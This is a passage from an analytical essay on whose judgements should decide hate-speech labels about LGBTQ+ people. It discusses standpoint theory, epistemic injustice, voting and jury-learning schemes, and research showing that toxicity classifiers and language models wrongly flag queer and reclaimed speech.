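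Research on cyberbullying provides some evidence of such a gap. Bhandari describes a study by Kim and colleagues (2021) that compared outsiders' labels with those of the people who wrote the posts. The outsiders were less likely to pick up implicit references to bullying. But Kim and colleagues also argued that the original victim could supply more context than a random annotator who had been bullied at some other time. A gay annotator reading a post about a stranger is more like that random annotator than like the victim.

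Annotators can also be given some of the knowledge they lack. Both papers by Fleisig and co-authors cite a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators were less likely to find posts in African American English offensive if they knew the dialect or the author's probable race. Telling annotators that a drag performer wrote the drag post might help in the same way, but only if whoever runs the project knows who wrote it and thinks it matters.

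According to Wylie, standpoint theorists agree that their theory must not assume that a group shares an essence, or that its members automatically know better. Wylie separates a social location, which people occupy, from a standpoint, which they achieve by thinking critically about how power shapes what they and others know. In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole compares this process to an expert's training. Toole argues that being marginalised brings some advantages in knowledge, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for the better understanding that a standpoint provides. A straight moderator who has spent years learning about anti-gay slang from gay colleagues could be a better annotator than a gay man who rarely goes online.

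This answers part of the objection that identity is a poor proxy for knowledge. Good evidence supports that objection. Orlikowski and colleagues found that knowing annotators' groups did not significantly improve predictions of their labels. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites 2025 work led by Orlikowski in which improvements often came from learning how each annotator behaves rather than from patterns shared across a demographic group. A standpoint theorist can accept this evidence and tell dataset builders to look for the knowledge directly, for instance by asking applicants to explain ten pieces of queer slang and hiring those who can.

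If we accept that reply, identity alone no longer gives LGBTQ+ annotators a special claim, though they would probably still be over-represented among those who pass the slang test. The argument from consequences is unaffected, because a bisexual woman who fails the test still has to live with the classifier's decisions.

### Listening without deferring

Pearlman and Williams give the example of a non-binary person who says that putting mermaids and aliens on the signs for gender-neutral toilets is harmful, however well meant. They argue that a cisgender listener should accept this judgement even if the speaker offers no reasons. Tilton and Toole disagree, arguing that someone who merely accepts the judgement cannot explain it to anyone else and will not recognise a similar mistake next time. They also worry that constant deference leaves marginalised people to do all the work of getting things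 right. They want listeners to give such testimony "special weight" and to find out the reasons for it.

Most annotation projects make this impossible because they collect labels without reasons, and a classifier has no way to obtain them. A research team that treats the in-group's labels as ground truth defers in the way Tilton and Toole criticise. A team could do better by asking for one sentence of explanation with each label. If the gay annotator wrote "Drag queens call each other old queens all the time", the other annotators could check this and perhaps change their labels.

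Deferring to a group also means choosing which members to defer to, which is difficult when they disagree, as Chance and colleagues' annotators did about the f-word. Tilton and Toole mention the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's warning that deference gives more influence to members who already have access to the discussion, usually the group's most advantaged. AI researchers can easily recruit queer people who work in AI, but these recruits may have little in common with a queer person who sleeps in a hostel and uses the platform on a borrowed phone.

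Some members of a minority also hold views that other members call hateful. A gay annotator who supports Gays Against Groomers, for example, might mark every "groomer" meme harmless. In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) argues that marginalised people don't automatically have epistemic privilege, because some of them accept oppressive ideologies. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, adds that a standpoint involves interpreting marginalised people's beliefs with ideological distortion in mind, rather than simply accepting them.

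This lets a standpoint theorist explain the annotator's labels away, but it is dangerous for dataset builders to use. Builders who remove members whose opinions they think are wrong will end up with a panel that agrees with them, and may then report its verdict as the community's. Tilton and Toole accept that marginalised people can have a "false consciousness", but they warn against using the idea to shield progressive views from legitimate criticism. Builders can fairly exclude an annotator who doesn't know how people use "groomer" as an accusation, but it is much harder to justify excluding one who knows and thinks the accusation is sometimes true. Keeping that second annotator means accepting that "the in-group's labels" will sometimes clear posts that GLAAD would want removed.

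Wylie argues that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for objective knowledge. A detached observer can miss what an involved one sees, and political commitment has sometimes led feminist scientists to test assumptions that nobody had examined. This responds to the general worry that it may seem odd to give any group the last word on speech about itself, when judges stand aside from cases in which they have an interest. Straight annotators aren't neutral either. For example, an annotator who attends a conservative church has an interest in whether the invented post about sex and marriage counts as hate.

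Wylie's argument is convincing as an account of how people find things out. But courts also exclude interested judges because the losing side needs grounds to trust the result. A user whose post is removed because of labels that only the post's targets supplied may doubt that the process was fair, even if the labels were accurate. Wylie's argument therefore supports including LGBTQ+ people on the panel more strongly than it supports a panel made up only of them.

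### Being wronged as a knower

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of the book *Epistemic Injustice*, describes cases in which a hearer's prejudice causes them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. A typical example is a police officer who doubts a witness because she is Black. Fricker calls this "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower" (p. 1, quoted in Maitra, 2010, *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that this is a wrong because the capacity to give knowledge to others is essential to human value. The officer therefore wrongs the witness even if other evidence later convicts the culprit.

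Testimonial injustice, in Fricker's sense, can occur in annotation projects. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite Kapania and colleagues (2023), who found that machine learning practitioners often treated diversity among annotators as a source of error and could not tell minority opinions from noise. Some blamed the variation on "questionable work ethics". A project manager would commit testimonial injustice by dropping a trans annotator's labels because "they see transphobia everywhere".

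Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues trace part of the problem to two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If four people misread the drag post and one understands it, that one is the statistical outlier, while the average reflects a prejudice.

Simply losing a vote is not testimonial injustice on Fricker's definition. In the drag example, nobody thought less of the gay annotator's judgement because he was gay, and his vote counted as much as anyone else's. Nor is it testimonial injustice on this definition when a program drops an annotator for disagreeing with the majority too often, although the result may be just as bad. Some philosophers think the definition is too narrow and that testimonial injustice does not require prejudice.

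Even where the charge applies, the remedy is to give people the credibility they deserve, which may not be more than others deserve. Fricker's argument also protects people on the other side of the dispute, because a manager who discards an evangelical annotator's labels on the assumption that evangelicals are bigots makes the same mistake. The argument is therefore a strong reason to examine a dissenting label before discarding it, but a weak reason to let any group's labels decide.

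Fricker's book also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make an experience understood because the shared vocabulary has no words for it. A form that offers only "hateful" and "not hateful" can have a similar effect on a small scale, because an annotator whose answer depends on who wrote the post cannot record that. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues recommend adding an "unsure" option and space for comments, which would at least let the annotator say so.

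### Verdicts or evidence

How much these arguments justify depends on what makes a post hateful. Fortuna and colleagues note that researchers have defined even the word "abusive" in two ways, by the author's intention to injure and by the presumed effect on the reader. An LGBTQ+ annotator's label is a different kind of evidence under each definition.

If the target group's response is what makes a post hateful, its members' labels should override outsiders' labels. Outsiders can only predict that response, and the outsiders in Suvarna and colleagues' study may have predicted it badly. But members may respond differently from one another, so a builder still needs a rule for a post that upsets half of them. The form also needs to ask annotators for their own response, not what a platform should delete.

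If a post's public meaning makes it hateful, as on Waldron's account, group members' labels are evidence of that meaning. They may be the best evidence available, since people who have heard an accusation all their lives tend to know what it means. But a whole panel of gay annotators could be wrong about a phrase, just as native speakers could be wrong about a word's origin. A historian who knows how campaigners used "corrupting the youth" in the 1970s would also have evidence to add, as would the opponents who use the phrase now.

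On the attitude account, whether a post is hateful depends on its author's attitude. Members of the minority group may be good at recognising camp humour and coded contempt, but the author knows more about that attitude than any of them and may lie about it.

Cercas Curry and colleagues distinguish offence from hate, and offence fits the first of these accounts best. Dataset builders could therefore accept LGBTQ+ annotators' answers to "Does this offend you?" as final, and treat everyone's answers to "Does this post degrade a group?" as evidence.

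### What each rule builds in

Most datasets use none of these refinements and take a majority vote. The case for voting comes from a theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. If each of five annotators independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. The majority is more accurate than a single annotator because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

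By the same arithmetic, if each annotator has only a 20% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time. Majority voting corrects scattered mistakes, but when annotators share a misreading, it makes the wrong label look more certain than it is.

Suppose that 80% of straight, cisgender annotators would mark the drag post hateful and only 20% of LGBTQ+ annotators would, that 10% of a large pool of annotators are LGBTQ+, and that a company draws five people at random for each post. The chance of drawing exactly k members is

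P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five. About 59% of posts get no LGBTQ+ annotator at all, 33% get one and 7% get two. LGBTQ+ annotators form a majority on about 0.9% of posts, or fewer than one in a hundred.

Assigning more randomly chosen annotators to each post makes group members even less likely to be the majority. With 15 annotators per post, members outnumber the others on about three posts in 100,000. The problem is worse for a smaller group. If 1% of the pool are trans, 95% of five-person panels have no trans member.

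The table shows how often the drag joke would end up with the label "hateful" under different rules, with the annotators' opinions unchanged.

| Rule | Joke labelled hateful | Moral position |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five people drawn at random | 89% | Everyone's opinion counts equally, whatever they know or stand to lose |
| The same five, with each LGBTQ+ vote counting nine times | 65% | LGBTQ+ people deserve half the total say |
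| Three LGBTQ+ annotators and three others; a tie means "hateful" | 71% | The two groups count equally; when in doubt, protect possible targets |
| The same six; a tie means "harmless" | 29% | The two groups count equally; when in doubt, protect speakers |
| Majority of five LGBTQ+ annotators | 6% | LGBTQ+ people alone should decide |
| Keep every vote from the random draw | No single label; on average, 74% say "hateful" | No opinion should disappear; someone decides later |

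**Majority vote** suits projects with strict prescriptive guidelines, as Bhandari argues, but it is harder to defend when annotators are giving their own opinions. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) notes that majority vote hides the views of groups with few members in the pool, such as older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of mostly younger crowd workers.

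**Weighting** gives erratic results in the example, though it looks like a compromise. LGBTQ+ annotators are a tenth of the pool, so a weight of nine gives them half the influence. When a panel has one LGBTQ+ member, that person outvotes the other four even if they all disagree, so a single careless click decides the label. When a panel has none, the weight has no effect.

With equal numbers from each group, the six annotators tie on 42% of attempts because the two groups' votes tend to cancel out. Whoever writes the tie-break rule then decides the label. That person may be a programmer who regards the rule as a technical detail, but changing it moves the joke's chance of being labelled hateful from 29% to 71%.

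**Using in-group labels as ground truth** avoids ties between the groups but requires someone to say which group is the target. That is easy for the drag post. For the post about women's races, one builder would name trans women and another female athletes, and that choice largely determines whether the post is labelled hateful. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein acknowledge that their approach has more difficulty with statements that set groups against each other. The rule also treats the disputed question of who is under attack as settled before labelling begins.

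### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers who want to preserve all the votes call their view perspectivism. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes a weak version, which considers several perspectives only during annotation, and a strong version, which also includes them in the model's output. For the drag post, a weakly perspectivist project might publish all five labels and still train its classifier on the majority label, while a strongly perspectivist one would build a classifier whose output shows that opinion is divided.

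The view depends on distinguishing error from what the linguist Barbara Plank calls human label variation, where more than one answer is plausible. An annotator who marks the drag post hateful after reading it twice is giving an opinion, while one who clicked the wrong button has made an error that isn't worth preserving. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues suggest ways to catch errors without penalising disagreement, such as showing annotators the same post twice to see whether they contradict themselves.

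A full set of votes is more informative than a single label, but a percentage alone can still hide how groups differ. On average, 74% of the random pool would call the drag post hateful, although LGBTQ+ people mostly defend it. Another post might also get 74%, but with LGBTQ+ people and everyone else equally likely to call it hateful. A classifier trained on the percentages would be given the same label for both posts.

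The platform still has to leave the post up or take it down. If it deletes everything above 70%, it is again using a kind of majority vote, and the moral decision is now where to set the threshold. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues similarly criticise perspectivist researchers in general for often avoiding the questions of whose perspective should count and which disagreements are acceptable. They propose choosing openly from a range between "democratic" methods, which weigh everyone's judgement equally, and "expert-driven" ones, which use only the judgements of people who know the subject. They treat lived experience as a kind of expertise.

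Personalised moderation could give each user a filter that matches their own judgement, instead of applying one judgement to everyone. How much this solves depends on what makes content hateful. If it is the target's response, personalisation solves much of the problem, because a gay man who minds "groomer" memes stops seeing them. But if it is the content's public meaning, his filter does very little, because his neighbours, his employer and his children's teachers still read that gay men are a danger to children. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues argue that personalisation only replaces one difficult question with another, which is when to allow it.

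### Predicting the missing votes

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein tried to address panels with no member of the target group. They used comments that each had five ratings on a scale from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The annotators had given their race, gender, LGBT status, politics and other details, and answered questions about their experience online.

One program learned to predict each annotator's rating from the comment and a description of the annotator. Another, trained on a different dataset, identified the group a comment might harm. Together, they could identify gay men, for example, as the group a new comment might harm, and predict how gay annotators would rate it. If the predicted ratings differed from the majority's, a moderator could review the comment.

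The system predicted the combined rating of annotators from the target group with an average error of 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a program that saw only the text. It also predicted more accurately how far those annotators disagreed with one another, which matters because a split within the group is a reason to involve a person.

But its weaknesses are in the areas that matter most for this subject. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the program identified exactly the right target groups 58% of the time. Its predictions were among the worst for transgender annotators, with an average error of more than 1.24 points on a five-point scale, though it did well for non-binary annotators. When the program was given only an annotator's LGBT status along with the text, its error was 1.0, worse than the 0.88 it achieved from the text alone. Extra information should not make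 predictions worse, so that result may reflect the training more than the annotators, but it provides no evidence that knowing LGBT status improves predictions.

The best single predictor of an annotator's ratings was whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Together with race and the kinds of social media the annotator used, that answer predicted ratings about as well as the full set of personal details. A company could therefore predict individual ratings without asking annotators their sexual orientation, which some could not safely reveal. It would still need to ask about it to know which ratings came from the target group.

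Fleisig, Abebe and Klein say that such predictions are no substitute for recruiting real members. They are clearly right on the argument from consequences, since predicting people's answers does not give them a say in the decision.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who runs the classifier choose whose views it predicts. The system learned from 17,280 annotators' ratings of 107,620 social media comments, with five ratings per comment, to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the make-up of a jury, usually of twelve, such as four LGBTQ+ people and eight others. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result, along with how often the juries differed.

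The jury's makeup can change with the subject. In one scenario, an online community reserves four jury seats for members of whichever group a news story is about, so stories on LGBTQ+ rights bring in more LGBTQ+ jurors. Four seats might change less than the community expects. With the opinions assumed for the drag post, a jury of four LGBTQ+ members and eight others would cast about seven of its twelve votes for "hateful". With six LGBTQ+ members, the average result would be a tie, and with seven, the jury would usually find the joke not hateful.

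Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-binary people on the juries was 31.5 times that in the original dataset, and the share of people who were not white was 2.9 times as high. Using these juries changed about 14% of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that the annotators had disagreed about.

That shows the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because no agreed standard existed to test them against. The study also provides little evidence about sexual orientation, because the moderators could fill seats only by gender, race and political affiliation and so could not ask for a gay or bisexual juror.

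The method's main advantage is openness. Under majority vote, the make-up of the annotator pool decides disputes, even though nobody chose it. With a jury, a company chooses the make-up and can publish it for users to criticise. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing it, but admit that someone could just as easily pick a jury of bigots, or use the jury to avoid blame for an unpopular decision. The simulated jurors also never talk to one another, so a juror who understands a joke cannot explain it to the other eleven.

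### Who the models predict badly

Both systems depend on predicting what a dissenting person would say, and later research has cast doubt on that step. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including several on hate speech. They compared how well the algorithms predicted each annotator's labels with how often other people had labelled the same texts differently.

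The algorithms were less accurate for annotators who disagreed more with others. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of its largest possible value, or about 0.4 when ratings run from 0 to 4. This is probably because an algorithm can do fairly well for a typical annotator just by predicting the usual answer, which doesn't work for an unusual one. The number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference to the error.

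Jury learning was not among the 15 algorithms, and Lowmanstone and colleagues did not look at sexual orientation or any other demographic detail. But a platform would simulate LGBTQ+ jurors precisely for the posts on which they disagree with everyone else. If the weakness applies there too, the simulated gay juror's judgements will tend towards the majority's view, and the company may believe it has consulted gay people when it has partly invented their opinions.

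Other researchers have moved away from demographic groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts annotators into clusters by how much they agree with one another. This doesn't require asking about anyone's private life, and it would put the supporter of Gays Against Groomers with the people he agrees with. On the argument from knowledge, that is an improvement. But agreeing with one another doesn't give the members of a cluster a claim to decide. If one cluster defends the drag post and another condemns it, someone still has to choose which to follow, and choosing by the argument from consequences would require asking who in each cluster is LGBTQ+.

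*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on modelling annotators' disagreement, finds that researchers' assessments of fairness remain "descriptive rather than normative". Researchers can report that a model predicts one group's judgements less accurately than another's, but they rarely say how much influence each group ought to have.

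## Why do automated systems take queer speech for hate?

Classifiers make some mistakes that disagreement among annotators cannot explain. They may flag "I am gay", which hardly any annotator would call hateful, because they learn from patterns across a whole dataset as well as from individual labels.

### How a neutral word gets a high score

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) summarises the best-known explanation, which comes from a 2018 paper by Dixon and colleagues. So much of the hate speech on social media contains the word "gay" that classifiers trained on it tend to treat the word itself as a sign of hate.

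An invented dataset shows the arithmetic. It has 10,000 posts, of which annotators have correctly labelled 1,000 as hateful. The word "gay" appears in 120 of the hateful posts (12%) and 80 of the 9,000 harmless ones (0.89%), so it is 13.5 times as common in hateful posts. A very simple classifier starts from the odds that any post is hateful, 1 to 9, and multiplies them by the ratio for each word. If "I" and "am" are equally common in both kinds of post, they change nothing:

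odds for "I am gay" = (1/9) × 13.5 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.60, but other words can lower the score. If "married" is half as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones, "My gay brother got married" scores 0.43. "My straight brother got married" scores only 0.05, assuming "straight" is neutral.

Newer classifiers use context, so they can learn to distinguish "I am gay" from a threat against gay people. But they need enough harmless examples to learn this, and a team that collects posts by searching for abuse will find few. In the invented dataset, adding 600 harmless posts containing "gay" would cut the share of "gay" posts that are hateful from 60% to 15%.

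Early scores from Perspective API fit this explanation only loosely. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017 "I am a gay woman" scored 0.66, "I am a white woman" 0.77 and "I am a black woman" 0.85. "I am a dyke" scored lowest, at 0.60, although people have long used the word as a slur. Perhaps any word common in arguments about identity, including "white", raises the score. Users had also noticed that Perspective gave short texts higher scores, so brevity may partly explain all four scores. According to the paper, Perspective had improved greatly by 2020.

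Automated systems can associate queer words with pornography in the same way. *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community's freedom of expression* (Sulmicelli, 2023) describes how Twitter blocked searches for "gay", "bisexual" and "trans" in 2017. The company blamed an out-of-date list of terms that often appear alongside adult content. In 2019 five YouTubers sued YouTube, alleging that its algorithms marked videos as adult content if their titles or captions contained words like "lesbian" or "transgender". A court dismissed the case because YouTube is not a state body, without deciding whether the allegation was true. YouTube denied having a list of such words but said its machine learning sometimes makes mistakes.

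A word unrelated to sexuality can have a similar effect. In March 2023 Twitter automatically removed thousands of tweets about a protest called the "Trans Day of Vengeance", on the grounds that "vengeance" implied violence. The mistake was crude but favoured neither side, since Twitter removed tweets by the protest's critics as well as its supporters.

Annotators' stereotypes can also affect a classifier, although the evidence here points more to missed abuse than to false alarms. Davani and colleagues asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups, including gay people, for warmth and competence, and then to label hate speech in 56 posts about those groups. Each extra point of perceived competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about the group. People who think a group incompetent may therefore overlook some attacks on it. The effect is small,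 about 23% across the whole scale, and they deliberately chose posts on which experts disagreed.

### What a search for slurs teaches

*Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media* (Wong, 2024) compares two classifiers that differed mainly in their training data, to see how collecting that data by keyword search affects a classifier. The first learned from tweets that another team had found by searching for slurs and controversial topics. The second learned from the English part of Chakravarthi and colleagues' dataset of comments on YouTube videos about LGBTQ+ subjects, which were included regardless of the words they contained.

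The slur-trained classifier scored slightly higher on the standard test, at 0.83 out of 1 against 0.81 for the YouTube-trained one, but each was tested on held-back posts from its own dataset. Wong then ran both on five years of monthly tweet samples from 12 countries. On average, the YouTube-trained classifier flagged 50 times as many tweets as the slur-trained one.

One reason may be that the tweets contained few slurs. In the American tweets, "gay" appeared 875 times and the f-word 11 times. Wong attributes this to Twitter's rules, which discourage slurs. If abusers stick to words that the platform allows, a classifier that relies on slurs will miss most of what they write.

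Nobody had labelled the new tweets, so the 50-fold gap does not show which classifier was more accurate. The YouTube-trained classifier flagged between 5% and 10% of tweets in every country, suspiciously close to the 5.8% of its training comments that were anti-LGBTQ+. The flagged tweets often contained words like "bible", "god" and "Adam", and Wong suspects that some were just religious. A classifier trained on Chakravarthi and colleagues' "Adam and Eve" examples might well flag the invented church post about marriage.

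Relying on slurs also produces odd false alarms. Wong believes the slur-trained classifier confused "dyke" with "Dylan", "Mike" and "like" because it processes words in fragments. In earlier work, Wong applied an older classifier to tweets from New Zealand, and it flagged "bugger", "digger" and "stagger". People in rural areas used such words more, so those areas appeared more hateful than the country as a whole.

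Perspective had a similar weakness. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compares its scores with people's ratings and categorises examples where the two differed most. Among comments that Perspective scored high but people found largely harmless, 82% contained profanity, such as "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Among those that Perspective scored low but people found harmful, the largest category, at 39%, was attacks on people's identity. Perspective could therefore flag a drag performer who swears affectionately and miss a politely worded attack on queer people.

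### Drag queens and white nationalists

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, tested Perspective on drag queens who had competed on *RuPaul's Drag Race*. Drag queens insult one another for fun, a practice linguists call "mock impoliteness". Linguists have found that it helps LGBTQ+ people to bond and to cope with hostility. The researchers compared the drag queens' accounts with accounts from a HuffPost list of 62 Twitter users who called themselves white nationalists and shared white supremacist content.

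Sulmicelli reports that, across 114,000 tweets, the drag queens' accounts had toxicity levels of about 17% to 38%, and the white nationalists' 21% to 29%. Perspective also gave high scores to single words: 76% for "gay", 61% for "lesbian" and 51% for "queer". The f-word scored 91% and "sissy" 83%.

Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a significant number of the drag queen contestants scored higher for toxicity than white nationalists did. The white nationalists' range of scores lies inside the drag queens' range, so at least one drag queen scored lower than every white nationalist. These results are more mixed than the summary in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), which says that an algorithm ranked the contestants' tweets as more toxic than white nationalists'.

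The comparison shows that a toxicity score is a poor measure of hate. Perspective was built to predict whether readers would find a text rude or disrespectful, and a white nationalist who calmly argues that Jews should lose the vote may not be rude. White nationalists who avoid slurs may also have been over-represented in the comparison, since Twitter could already have removed those who used them.

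The drag queens' high scores are weaker evidence of bias against queer people in particular, because they may have resulted just from swearing. A comparison with straight comedians who swear as much would have helped to separate the two explanations. The scores for the single words "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" are better evidence of bias, since none of these is ordinarily a swear word, although few people post a single word on its own.

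The account levels also do not show how many tweets a platform would have deleted. An account's level could be 30% because every tweet scored 0.30, or because a third scored 0.90 and the rest 0. A platform that deleted tweets scoring 0.85 or higher would remove none of the first account's tweets and a third of the second's.

Researchers have a few weeks left to repeat the test. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw, the part of Google that runs Perspective, says AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Perspective will still have some influence after it closes, because Detoxify, a free classifier that many social scientists use, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

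### The same words from a member and an outsider

A reclaimed slur is harder to classify than the word "gay", because whether it is acceptable often depends on who is speaking. Dorn and colleagues built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex to test this. They started with three million tweets by about 3,000 people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and picked those that Detoxify had rated highly toxic even though they used a slur in a way that might not be derogatory. Replacing each slur with a gap gave 109 templates, such as "intergenerational (slur) friendships are soooo important". They then filled the gaps with eight words, from "queer", which many people now use neutrally, to harsh slurs for trans women.

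Six gender-queer annotators, recruited through Queer in AI, judged the results. Dorn and colleagues use "gender-queer" for anyone whose gender identity falls outside social norms, including trans and non-binary people. Two annotators judged each text twice, once as if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets and once as if the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author was in the group and 82.4% harmful if the author was not.

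Part of this gap comes from the definition of harm that the annotators received. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively, applied only to outsiders. The other two, making another person reasonably fear injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, applied to anyone. Under this definition, a gay man who calls another gay man the f-word to humiliate him does no harm unless he also meets one of those two criteria. The annotators may not have followed it so literally, since they were more likely to call a member's text harmful when it applied the slur to somebody else.

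Some of the outsider versions are also hard to imagine. For example, an outsider who posts "i love being a himbo (slur)" would have to be lying or playing a part. The 82.4% figure therefore reflects how annotators judged members' sentences when they imagined outsiders writing them, and is weak evidence about the slurs that outsiders actually post.

Dorn and colleagues report 83% agreement on texts written by group members (kappa 0.80) and 69.5% on texts written by outsiders (kappa 0.60). The first kappa is surprisingly high. Annotators could answer "harmful", "not harmful" or "uncertain", and two people who use three answers in the same proportions agree by chance at least a third of the time, so 83% agreement gives an ordinary kappa of at most about 0.75. Dorn and colleagues may have counted near misses as partial agreement. They also removed 88 cases in which one annotator answered "harmful"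 and the other "not harmful", so the remaining cases are easier than those a platform would have to moderate.

They tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They report precision, the share of flagged texts that the annotators had called harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the system flagged. When GPT-3.5 saw only the text and the definition, its precision on the 752 member-written cases was 0.18 and its recall 0.97. Together, these give the rate of false alarms:

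- If 15.5% of the 752 texts were harmful, that is about 117 harmful and 635 harmless ones.
- GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful texts, or about 113.
- Those 113 were 18% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 628 texts in all.
- That leaves 515 false alarms, or 81% of the 635 harmless texts.

A program that flagged every text would have had a precision of 0.155 and a recall of 1, which is not much worse.

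Dorn and colleagues then told the models whether the author was a member of the group. On its own, this hardly changed LLaMA 2's precision, which was 0.19 without the information and 0.18 with it. Adding four worked examples with explanations made a large difference. The table shows the same calculation for all three models.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged: text only | Harmless texts flagged: author's group and examples | Harmful texts missed: text only | Harmful texts missed: author's group and examples |
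|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 3% | 10% |
| LLaMA 2 | 71% | 22% | 10% | 22% |
| Mistral | 38% | 11% | 35% | 72% |

Mistral improved mostly by flagging fewer texts overall, both harmful and harmless. LLaMA 2's improvement is more impressive because it flagged less than a third as many harmless texts as before and still caught more than three-quarters of the harmful ones.

No system could have done well on both versions without information about the author, because roughly two-thirds of the texts are harmless when a member of the group writes them and harmful when an outsider writes the same words. Dorn and colleagues suggest that the models score every text as if an outsider wrote it. The choice of slur also affected the models more than the annotators, explaining at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores when given only the text, but no more than 5% of the variation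 in the annotators' labels.

Sometimes the text itself identifies the author as a member of the group, as in a joke that not everyone in the group can code because "some of us are actually really dumb". Both annotators saw such signs in 464 cases. Hardly any of these texts were harmful. The published recall figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that there were only 15. With so few harmful texts to find, precision is low even if a model makes fewer false alarms. Dorn and colleagues stress that the models performed worst on this group, with GPT-3.5's precision falling to 0.05. But by the same calculation as before, GPT-3.5 flagged about 59% of the harmless texts in this group, compared with 81% overall, and LLaMA 2 flagged about 45%, compared with 71%. The models apparently did respond to words like "us", but they still flagged far too many harmless texts.

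These error rates don't apply to queer people's posts in general. Dorn and colleagues chose texts that one classifier had already misjudged, and added words that the original writers had not used. The models they tested are also several generations old. Suvarna and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-4o, but not on posts chosen because they contained slurs.

### Guessing who the author is

A more recent test, MULTIPRIDE, took place in February 2026 at EVALITA, an Italian event where research teams compete on the same language-processing tasks. The teams received tweets in Italian, Spanish and English that contained an LGBTQ+ term, often a slur. Their systems had to classify whether each tweet used the term in a reclaimed way. One version of the task provided only the tweet, and the other added the author's profile biography.

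One entry, *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), is subtitled "Is It Hate Speech or Reclaimed?", but the task's labels don't quite match that question, because the "non-reclaimed" tweets include neutral uses as well as insults. A platform that deleted everything labelled "non-reclaimed" would also delete news reports and complaints about abuse.

The teams had few examples of reclaimed slurs to learn from, only 207 among the 1,086 Italian tweets and 133 among the 876 Spanish ones. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) adds that people reclaim slurs differently in each language, so a system that handles English sarcasm may miss Italian cultural cues. That team set a separate decision threshold for each language and created extra examples by translating tweets into another language and back. Translating slang this way may be risky, because it easily loses the affection in a word like the Spanish "marica".

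Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to supply the missing information about the author. They assumed that LGBTQ+ people are more likely than others to use slurs in a reclaimed way, and built their system in three steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, read each tweet and biography and guessed whether they suggested that the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community or stood with it. It answered "yes" for 430 of the Italian tweets and 362 of the Spanish ones.
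2. A smaller model learned to reproduce these guesses. It matched them about 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish.
3. The final system combined this model with another that had learned about reclaimed slurs directly. A set of weights, which the system also learned, determined how much each model contributed to the decision on a given tweet.

The extra information about authors did not help. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish during development, while a simpler system scored 0.90 and 0.67. Tedeschini and Fasulo call the results statistically equivalent, which slightly overstates the evidence. The differences were not statistically significant, but the development sets probably contained only about 31 reclaimed uses in Italian and 20 in Spanish, too few to reveal a modest difference. The simpler system also read the biographies,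 so the comparison shows only that guessing the author's community added nothing to reading the profile as ordinary text. It does not show whether profiles help at all.

The guesses may have been of so little use because most tweets by authors whom DeepSeek linked to the community were not labelled as reclaimed: at least 223 of 430 in Italian (52%) and 229 of 362 in Spanish (63%). Some authors who do reclaim slurs also don't mention their sexuality in their profiles. One person tweeted in Spanish about waking up more "marica" than ever, but their biography listed only "architect" and a city in Colombia.

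### The dangers of guessing

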